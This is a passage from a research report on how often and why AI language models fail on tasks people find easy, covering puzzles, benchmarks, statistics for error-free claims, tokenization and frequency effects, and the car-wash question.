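| One | 47 | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Two | 53 | 24.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 57 | 12.6% | 4.7% |

With reasoning on, the model solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. But its errors still followed human difficulty. Those 43 puzzles accounted for just over half of its errors, and it failed on them almost six times as often as on the puzzles that all three people had solved.

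Reasoning strengthened this pattern, as it did on the Korean exam. It removed about half of the errors on the puzzles nobody solved and 63 to 74 percent of the errors in each of the other groups, so the share of errors on the puzzles nobody solved rose from 38 to 53 percent.

Even so, the model failed about one time in 21 on the easiest group, the puzzles that all three people had solved. Some of these puzzles may not have been very easy, since three answers are too few to measure difficulty well. If half of all Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three people will solve it. More answers per puzzle would show whether the model's errors in this group were on the harder puzzles.

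The model was also less likely than a person to leave a blank when it didn't know. Van Noord and Voors examined one full set of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and one from the better of the two people who had attempted every puzzle. After allowing for alternative correct answers, the person failed on 78 puzzles and left 47 of them blank. The model failed on 25. It left 7 of those blank because it ran out of tokens, often after repeatedly considering the same candidate words. On the other 18 it gave a wrong word, with nothing to warn the user.

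### Effort that follows human effort

There is broader evidence that models reason at greater length on problems people find demanding. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to answer. They used seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms, formal logic and intuitive reasoning (*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, 2025). The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Longer reasoning went with longer human times both across problems within a task and across kinds of task.

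Arthur found the same relationship in the stories, though it was weaker. After adjusting for item length, the correlation between reasoning length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across the seven reasoning-trained models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. Its reasoning-trained relative, R1, reached 0.33, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reasoning training may therefore not be necessary for a model's reasoning length to track human response time.

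The match also doesn't show that models and people solve problems in the same way. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) repeated six of the tasks with GPT-OSS-120B and varied how much it reasoned. On five of the six, accuracy barely changed, even when they removed the reasoning. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer with two digits. The researchers think models may write more on hard problems simply because their training examples paired hard problems with long solutions.

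*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) supports part of this explanation. The match with human times stayed almost the same at three levels of reasoning effort, which suggests that models acquire it in training. But the paper also found that reasoning length followed fine-grained differences in how hard people find arithmetic problems, which is hard to reconcile with Vankov and colleagues' result for sums. Vankov and colleagues used only 12 problems to compare one-digit and two-digit sums, so a larger set might resolve the disagreement.

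Vankov and colleagues' criticism is about whether models think like people, but their results also matter to users who only want to know whether long reasoning is a warning of errors. If accuracy hardly depends on how much a model writes, the length of its reasoning on a problem may not indicate whether its answer is right.

The best evidence for the claim about effort and the claim about errors therefore comes partly from different tasks. The correlations for effort are strongest on de Varda and colleagues' arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The best evidence for errors comes from the stories and the Dutch puzzles, while the ARC puzzles give only weak support. The Korean exam supports both claims on average, but it measures human difficulty by error rates rather than time, and the strongest models made too few errors on it to test the claim about errors.

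When a model answers the same problem several times, the length of its answers may still help identify errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with five reasoning-trained models and found that both spent more effort on harder problems. On the same problem, however, the models wrote more when they were wrong than when they were right, while people spent less time when they were wrong. An unusually long answer to an easy question could therefore be a reason to check it, but only if the user knows how long the model's answers to that question usually are.

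## Whether any easy region is free of errors

GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one in 21 of the Dutch puzzles that all three people had solved, but those puzzles still take some thought. A model could miss a few of them and still never fail at tasks almost anyone can do, such as counting the mugs in a picture. If there is any range of inputs on which models make no errors, it should be among tasks that easy.

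### An exam made of elementary tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, made up of 544 short prompts written to be easy to explain and solve. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Another is to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

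The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model solves a task every time. They tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The table shows the results for the five best.

| Score | What earns credit | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | A correct answer on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| Family pass@4 | Success at least once when the model can retry | 100% |
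| Family pass⁴ | Success on all four versions, consistently across repeated attempts | 80.5–92.4%, averaging 85.8% |

The top models could therefore do every kind of task in the exam, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the drop from about 97 percent to 85.8 percent comes from requiring a model to get all sixteen answers in a family right, from four attempts at each of four prompts. A model that was right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would do this in only 61 percent of families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in a minority of families. At 97 percent accuracy, a typical top model would have made errors in about 19 families, with three or four wrong answers out of sixteen in each.

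People would not score 100 percent under this rule either. Someone who got only one prompt in 200 wrong would pass about 92 percent of the families, the same as the best model. The LessWrong page *studies of human error rate* notes that research on human reliability finds surprisingly high error rates on basic tasks, even when people double-check. So a score below 100 percent shows that a model makes errors, but not that it is less reliable than a careful person. Testing that would require people to answer the same families repeatedly under the same rule.

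Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. The high share of visual errors partly reflects the exam's content, since 316 of the 544 prompts include a picture. But on average, a prompt with a picture still produced at least twice as many wrong answers as a text-only one. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

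If the errors of the top five models split in the same way, at most about 2 percent of those models' answers to text-only prompts were wrong. Using only text is safer, but a 2 percent error rate would still be too high for work that nobody checks.

### Prompts that a model had already failed

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that had produced at least one error in testing. They tried each candidate four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) and dropped it if all twenty attempts were correct. They built the families from the 321 prompts that passed this and their other checks.

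The filter strongly favours tasks that models fail more often. A prompt that every model gets wrong 3 percent of the time has a 46 percent chance of producing at least one error in twenty attempts. If the failure rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is 2 percent. The exam therefore contains almost no easy questions that models almost never get wrong, although these could make up most of the easy questions people ask.

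Suppose a model gets 3 percent of the exam's prompts wrong and answers every other kind of easy question correctly. If one easy question in twenty resembles the exam's prompts, the model fails on 0.15 percent of easy questions overall. If half of them do, it fails on 1.5 percent. Choosing between those figures requires knowing how many candidates the filter rejected and whether the candidates resembled what people ask in practice. They probably did not, because the researchers decided which abilities to test by starting from failures that people had shared widely on social media.

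The researchers also required that a failure have "shock value", meaning that it would look absurd in such a capable model. The exam is good evidence that discordance still exists, because the best models of late 2026 sometimes fail on some of its tasks that look easy to people. But a collection of shocking failures can't be used to estimate how often a user will encounter one.

The exam's tasks could also vary more in human difficulty than its name implies. Kelly and colleagues aim for tasks that a majority of people can complete, and a task that a third of people get wrong would meet that standard. If a model's errors fell mostly on such tasks, its failures would be more concordant with human difficulty than the examples suggest, and there might still be a safe region among the tasks nearly everyone can do.

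### Mistakes in the answer key

Some apparent failures on easy questions occur because the official answer is wrong. A few wrong answers in the key hardly matter when models score 60 percent, but when they score 99 percent, every remaining "error" could be a mistake in the key.

Older benchmarks contain many wrong labels and ambiguously worded questions. Correcting them removes some apparent failures but not all. After researchers revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove these flaws, leading models still failed on some elementary-school word problems. The flaws had made it hard to tell real failures from false ones, so a model could seem to have reached the limit of a test while it was still making real errors.

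Wrong answer keys probably explain few of the top models' errors on Humanity's First Exam. If a key is wrong, a model that can solve the question will usually be marked wrong on every attempt. The top five models succeeded on every family when they could retry, which suggests that their errors were intermittent.

Ambiguous wording is harder to rule out. In the picture of coffee mugs, people might disagree about which ones count as being at the front. A model that includes a doubtful mug on one attempt and leaves it out on the next would look unreliable, even though it had seen the picture correctly both times. Researchers could have several careful people answer each prompt independently, then drop the prompts on which they disagree.

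### Eight tasks from economics experiments

A fairer sample of simple tasks comes from experimental economics. Economists study how hard people work by paying them to do small, tedious jobs called real-effort tasks. They designed these tasks for people, so the sample isn't biased toward tasks that language models fail.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of the tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model saw each task as an image with written instructions and attempted it 20 times. The table shows the average accuracy across all 23 models.

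| Task | What the participant does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Finds the two numbers in a 4×4 grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Letter decoding | Uses a key to turn seven digits into letters | 94.1% |
| Sequence completion | Gives the next number in a sequence | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Copies twelve distorted letters and digits | 77.4% |
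| String entry | Copies nine special characters, including spaces | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros | Counts the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Completes a 6×6 grid | 25.0% |

Most people would probably rather copy nine characters than search a grid for two decimals that add up to 10, but the models did far better at the search. Belotti and colleagues point out that tasks economists regard as demanding, such as addition, were among the easiest to automate, while counting zeros, which takes less thought, was among the hardest.

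The averages include cheap and older models, but neither task was close to safe even for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It counted the zeros correctly 85 percent of the time and copied the string correctly 75 percent of the time, the best result of any model on that task.

The experiment's limits may have caused some of the failures. A model had 120 seconds and 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, for each answer, and any answer that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. Those limits are ample for a sum but tight for going through 150 digits one at a time or solving a Sudoku. They are a less convincing explanation for the failures on string entry, where the answer is nine characters long.

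Addition is the closest thing to a safe region in these results. All 23 models got every sum right, giving 460 correct answers in total. Zhou and colleagues found no such region among models from 2020 to 2023, although their benchmark contained very few sums this small.

### A test that models mastered in months

Any list of easy tasks that models fail can go out of date quickly, as it did with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in late March 2026. A model has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out the rules and reach the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that at least two people without special training had solved each of the 135 game environments, and that no leading model had yet scored as high as 1 percent.

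Less than six months after the release, a model had solved most of the test. The foundation published the later scores in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
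| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies, so 62.7 percent is the figure comparable with the earlier ones. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. With the same model on the same day, switching to this harness removed nearly all of the remaining failures. So whether a task is hard for a model can depend on the product around it, and a user may not know which version they have.

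Tasks in ARC-AGI-3 also aren't easy in the way that a short sum is. If ten people each have a 30 percent chance of solving a game, at least two will solve it 85 percent of the time. Requiring two people to succeed therefore shows that ordinary people can solve a game, but not that most would find it easy.

Still, the rapid progress supports the optimistic view that models are failing on fewer and fewer of the tasks people can do. The same may happen with Humanity's First Exam, on which Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress over six months. To keep the exam difficult, Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that models still get wrong. It also keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

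New prompts keep the exam useful for finding weaknesses, but they make a falling error rate harder to observe. If contributors replace every task that models master with one that models fail, scores could stay the same for years while errors on easy tasks become rare in ordinary use. A fixed random sample of everyday questions would show the change.

### How many correct answers it takes

A short calculation gives the number of correct answers that a claim of safety requires. If a model's true failure rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers n questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

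(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers, all correct. If the model makes even a few mistakes, many more answers are needed.

| Errors observed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Answers needed to claim under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | About 6,300 |
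| 5 | 10.5 / n | About 10,500 |

The 460 correct sums in Belotti and colleagues' experiment give an upper limit of about 0.65 percent on the failure rate of the 23 models taken together. For any one model, the 20 correct answers alone can't exclude a failure rate as high as 14 percent, though a rate that high is very unlikely for simple addition, given how well the other models did.

The small categories in Humanity's First Exam have the same problem. Its basic arithmetic category contains 12 prompts, so a model that gets all of them right in one attempt each could still fail on 22 percent of similar prompts.

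A model also needs a failure rate well below the claimed one to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.1 percent, it will answer 3,000 questions without a mistake only 5 percent of the time. At 0.01 percent, it will do so about 74 percent of the time. A single error in 3,000 answers therefore leaves open whether the region is safe.

Repeating the same questions is an easy way to reach 3,000 answers, but it gives weaker evidence of a low error rate than 3,000 independent answers would. Suppose a model answers all 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam correctly four times each. If those 2,176 answers were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.14 percent. But the answers within a family are closely related. If each family counts as only one independent answer, the limit is 2.2 percent. For new kinds of task, the right limit lies between the two,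 probably nearer the higher one.

Researchers also have to define the region before they look at the results. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of questions in each of 20 categories, and each category has 100 questions. By luck alone, it will get a perfect score in about seven of them. If someone then declares those seven categories safe, the model will still fail on about 1 percent of new questions from them. A fresh set of questions from those categories would show the mistake, if the set is large enough.

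Even a large test measures a model's reliability only on questions like the ones in it. A model that answers three thousand typed sums correctly could still make mistakes on sums in a photograph of a receipt. Users would also need a new test whenever the company changed the model, because the old results would be for a version they no longer use.

### What a curve fitted to longer tasks implies

Direct tests need many questions, so one alternative is to estimate reliability on easy tasks from results on harder ones. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes figures that make this possible. It fits a curve relating a model's success on software tasks to the time those tasks take people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success, and its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which that chance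 is 80 percent.

METR originally estimated horizons of 289 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its curve is logistic, with the log-odds of success falling in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · ln(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success. At 80 percent, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386. On the right, ln(289 / 27) is 2.371, so the slope β is about 0.585. At 99 percent, the left side is ln 99, or 4.595, and solving for t gives:

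t = 289 × e^(−4.595 / 0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes

That is about 7 seconds. The same calculation gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | About 0.1 seconds |

Taken literally, the curve leaves no useful safe region, because nobody can even read a software task in a tenth of a second. A longer 50 percent horizon wouldn't help much by itself, though a steeper curve would help more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. With the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 22 seconds or less.

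But the extrapolation is fragile, because a small change in the 80 percent horizon changes the 99 percent horizon a lot. If the 80 percent horizon were 40 minutes instead of 27, the 99 percent horizon would be 25 seconds instead of 7. The 50 and 80 percent horizons also have to come from the same version of METR's test. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes, so combining that figure with the older 27 minutes would give the wrong slope.

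The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who completed a task, and uses an estimate if nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If both horizons moved together, the 99 percent length would be between 3 and 15 seconds. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

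More seriously, the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for models may not be a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a method that allows a curve. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. On METR's straight line, Claude Opus 4.5 would fail on 21 percent of 30-minute tasks and 6 or 7 percent of 3-minute ones. Fithian's curve removes most of that difference, so giving a model only short tasks might barely reduce its errors.

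Broken tasks would also distort the extrapolation. If 2 percent of the short tasks had faulty scoring, even a perfect model could not reach 99 percent on them, and the fitted curve would be too flat.

The time people need is also a crude way to define an easy region, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Adding three 3-digit numbers takes many people longer than 7 seconds, yet Claude Opus 4.5 and the other 22 models in Belotti and colleagues' experiment never got such a sum wrong. The same models usually failed to copy nine characters, which people can do quickly. A boundary based on both time and the kind of task might therefore enclose an error-free region that one based on time alone would miss.

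## Why models fail on inputs that people find easy

Models get many easy pictures wrong because they misperceive them, but that can't explain their errors on plain text. Karpathy argues that models improve on tasks where they can practise and have their results checked. His account predicts which kinds of task models will lag on, but not what goes wrong on a particular easy question. Researchers have proposed several more specific causes, and more than one can contribute to a single wrong answer.

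### Tokens in place of letters

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. "Strawberry" might reach the model as two or three numbers, which don't show how many r's the word contains. A person can count the r's by looking at the letters, but the model has to rely on token spellings it learned from other text. Scrambled words make this harder, because "myyum" probably breaks into different tokens from "yummy".

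*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* compares models with people on 58 puzzles from the New York Times Spelling Bee. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player lists as many words of four or more letters as possible, all containing one required letter. The study tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 combinations of model and settings, and used results from 10,000 players per puzzle. Players found "data" 91.1 percent of the time, while the models found it 6.2 percent of the time. The results for "papa" and "toon" were similar.

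These miss rates partly reflect weak models. Thirty of the 39 combinations used Qwen3, and even the best of those listed only about 13 words for puzzles that averaged 47 answers. A model that lists so few words will miss most answers, easy or hard. Across all combinations, models missed nearly three-quarters of four-letter answers. Human players could also use hints.

But "data" was hard for the stronger models too. It was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 combinations had 195 chances to find it, and they found it about 12 times. Even if all 12 successes came from the nine Claude and GPT-5-mini combinations, they would still have missed it in about 33 of their 45 chances.

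Tokens explain less of this than one might expect. No model listed a word containing a forbidden letter, so the models seem to have known which letters were in the words they wrote. They had trouble coming up with the words. The number of tokens in a word also made little difference. Among the Qwen models, which all split text the same way, it did not predict success once the researchers accounted for word length. The models found 30.7 percent of four-letter words that form one token and 29.7 percent of those that form two.

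This comparison doesn't rule out tokenization as the cause, because a single token hides a word's letters just as two tokens do. A better test would give the same puzzles to otherwise similar models that read text letter by letter. The researchers suspect instead that models miss words with unusual letter patterns, such as the repeated a's in "data", because they assign those patterns a low probability outside a sentence. They have not tested this hypothesis.

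### Common tasks and common answers

Other tasks provide better evidence that models favour probable text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that learning to predict text affects everything else a model does. They predicted that a model would do better when a task is common in its training text and when the right answer is probable text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.

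Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by three to one. If the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary writing, combining these odds favours the wrong sentence by ten to three. A person who applies the decoding rule letter by letter would get the right sentence however unusual it was.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

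| Task | What changes | Accuracy, common or probable case | Accuracy, rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, its output was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This output is fluent English, so a user who didn't check it against the encoded text would have no reason to doubt it.

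The same effect appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These pairs are useful because both versions take a person about the same amount of work. The researchers chose tasks to cause these errors, so the pairs don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Like models, people find familiar words and tasks easier, so frequency produces discordance mainly where people can follow a rule that works equally well for common and rare cases.

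*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) bases a test on the same idea. A model that has learned the rule for decoding a shift cipher should manage both a shift of three and a shift of six, because they take the same skills. The test varies the shift and uses nonsense words as well as English ones to check whether a model has learned the rule or only its common uses.

Reasoning training weakened the effect of a task's rarity on accuracy. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the usual first letters. But two tasks can differ in difficulty even when a model scores almost perfectly on both, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview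 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. That 45-point gap is larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, but GPT-4 was less accurate on the most probable answers, which limited how far its accuracy could drop. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could favour probable text both when writing its reasoning and when choosing between lines of reasoning.

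### The car-wash question

The puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away involves no rare task or unusual wording. A Mastodon user put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral in February 2026. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car behind, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of 53 models by the company Opper AI. On a single attempt, 42 models recommended walking, and only five answered correctly in all ten trials.

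*BrainBench* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to the pattern that people usually walk to nearby places. The question gives the distance but doesn't mention that the person must bring the car. Models averaged 40 percent on questions with an unstated physical requirement.

Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the question affected the answer. They used a version in which the car wash is 100 metres away and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

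s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". Five Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored between 2.2 and 13.8. Even at 2.2, "walk" is nine times as probable as "drive".

The researchers then changed either the distance or the goal and recorded how much the score changed. When they replaced the distance with 100 kilometres and the goal with buying a coffee, the new distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the new goal. But 100 kilometres is an extreme replacement, which inflates the ratio. When they made both parts vaguer instead, the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the distance mattered more than the goal, but don't rely on the exact ratio.

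They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, which people can visit without a car. A model that took the requirement into account would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. The table shows the shortest distance tested at which each model preferred driving, and it includes a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
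|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

The goal did matter, because every model switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for the coffee shop. In six of the models, though, the goal only changed the distance at which they switched. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, but its preference was weaker at short distances than at long ones.

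These scores measure a model's immediate choice between two words, before it has written anything. Models were also tested on a wider set of questions about objects that had to be present, and this time they could write an answer. Qwen3.5-27B was right 78 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B, which had chosen correctly on the car wash question, was right only 32 percent.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model noticed the requirement. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differ by a few words, and a hidden requirement rules out the obvious shortcut in only one of them. The researchers kept only pairs on which human raters largely agreed about both answers. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right at least 92 percent of the time on most kinds of requirement, but only 73 percent of the time when an object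 had to be present. GPT-5.4 was right on 47 percent of these questions.

The models avoided the shortcut 19 to 28 percent of the time even when nothing ruled it out. Some of their correct answers may therefore come from a general tendency to choose the more laborious option. The car-wash question had also gone viral before the test, so it may have been in the models' training data.

Models may fail to apply the requirement even when they can recognise it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They had selected requests that a strong model failed, and the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 54.8 percent of the time. Some models recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86 percent of the cases where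 it recognised the problem.

When the researchers removed the original task from cases like these, the models could often state the relevant common sense, which is unsurprising because they had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. This result is weaker evidence about cases where the model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

### Half-learned intermediate steps

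A network may also fail on an easy input because it has only partly learned an intermediate quantity it needs. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, an October 2026 preprint by Ioannis Tsiokos, studies this with an invented game simple enough that every right answer can be calculated.

In each round, the network reads four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. Adding the weights gives five totals, but only the total in slot 1 matters. Measured in twelfths of a unit, a total of 12 or less is low, 13 to 23 is neutral, and 24 or more is high. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the chances for the next round:

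| Mode | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To predict these chances, the network has to store the mode and compute whether the slot 1 total is low, neutral or high.

Tsiokos trained small networks to make this prediction without giving them the totals, then fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the networks' internal activity to test which totals could be read from it. Training raised the probes' accuracy on the slot 1 total, which the networks needed for the prediction, from 26–37 percent to 97–98 percent. Accuracy on the other slots' totals fell from 24–37 percent to 5–10 percent.

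On average, the networks' predictions were almost exactly right, but on some specially constructed sequences their error reached about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between the predicted and true chances. The two rows of the table also differ by 0.25 on this measure, so the networks did about as badly as if they had confused on with off. Some of these sequences contained eight neutral rounds in a row, through which a network has to remember the mode. Such a run has only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of occurring, so errors on it barely affect the average.

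Other errors came from misreading the slot 1 total. Three later networks, each tested on all 24,435 possible sets of totals, made 473 classification errors in total. In 433 of these, the slot 1 total was near a cutoff (11 to 13 or 23 to 25), although fewer than 4 percent of all possible sets fall in those ranges. A person who had added up the weights could easily tell 12 from 13.

Further experiments separated several ways in which the prediction can go wrong even if a network has learned the totals fairly well:

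- *The totals may not reach the prediction.* Three networks learned to output the totals as well as the prediction, and made 1,693 misreadings between them. When Tsiokos fed the learned totals into the prediction, the number fell to 199.
- *They may arrive in an awkward form.* Three networks that received the exact totals made 2 misreadings when each possible value had its own input, and 448 when the totals arrived as ordinary numbers.
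- *Later training may damage them.* Starting from a network that got the totals right in all 1,555 test cases, one more training step on the prediction alone left 393, 5 and 518 correct in three runs. Smaller training steps did much less damage.

The networks in each of these comparisons had the same training data, so gaps in that data, which are central to Gans's model, can't explain the differences.

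These networks had only about 40,000 parameters and were not language models. Some of their failures remained unexplained, including errors by networks that received the exact totals. If language models learn to carry digits in a similarly partial way, they could get most sums right and still fail on a few that look no harder. To test this, researchers would need to find out how a language model represents the carries and whether its answers depend on them.

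### What scale and reasoning would remove

Written reasoning lets a model work around tokens by listing a word's letters separately before using them. In the Spelling Bee puzzles, reasoning helped every model tested both with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5's score, which combines how many of its words were valid with how many of the answers it found, rose from 0.36 to 0.68 out of 1.

Larger models also found more words, with the score rising from 0.19 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.34 for the largest, but their errors did not become more human-like. The correlation between the words that models missed and the words that players missed stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 across the four standard Qwen3 sizes.

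Scale may also help with rare tasks, since more training text contains more examples of them, but common answers will still be more probable than rare ones. Step-by-step instructions can reduce the gap between common and rare cases. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), such instructions helped most on uncommon cipher shifts, possibly because they covered what to do at the end of the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run code. A short program decodes every shift equally well, so how common the answer is would no longer matter, provided the model wrote the program correctly and used it.

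Larger models do not always handle hidden requirements better than smaller ones. Qwen3-14B favored walking to the car wash more strongly than Qwen3-8B did. But some newer models do much better. On Li and colleagues' wider set of questions about objects that had to be present, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91 percent correctly and Llama 4 Scout 29 percent.

Asking models for more reasoning has helped less than it first seemed to. On the same set, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its overall score from 51 to 58 percent. But the gain came from questions where the hidden requirement no longer applied, and its score on the main group of questions with a hidden requirement fell from 67 to 57 percent. On the 100 closely matched pairs, telling four models to think step by step barely changed how well they distinguished the two versions, though some of those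 models already reasoned without the instruction.

Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts greatly reduced the failures in their test. But every request in the test contained a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat all requests as suspect would also have raised its score.

Written reasoning might help with half-learned intermediate steps in the same way as the connection that Tsiokos added, since a model that writes down a subtotal can use it in later steps. In the small networks, that connection removed most of the misreadings. More training might not remove the rest if it rewards only the final answer, because such training damaged totals in those networks that had been exact. Researchers could test the effect of scale by training language models of several sizes on a task with known intermediate quantities and checking whether the errors near the cutoffs disappear.

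## How wording and random sampling change the answer

When a question is easy for people but hard for a model, the model may still answer it correctly some of the time. Its answer can change because someone words the question differently, the software picks tokens at random, or the computer rounds its arithmetic differently. Each source of variation needs a different remedy. Asking again can correct a random error, but an error caused by the wording will probably recur if the wording stays the same.

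### Where the variation comes from

Wording can change a model's answer because the model calculates the probability of each token from all the text before it. "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" are different sequences of tokens and resemble different kinds of training text, so the probabilities for the first token of the answer differ between the two prompts.

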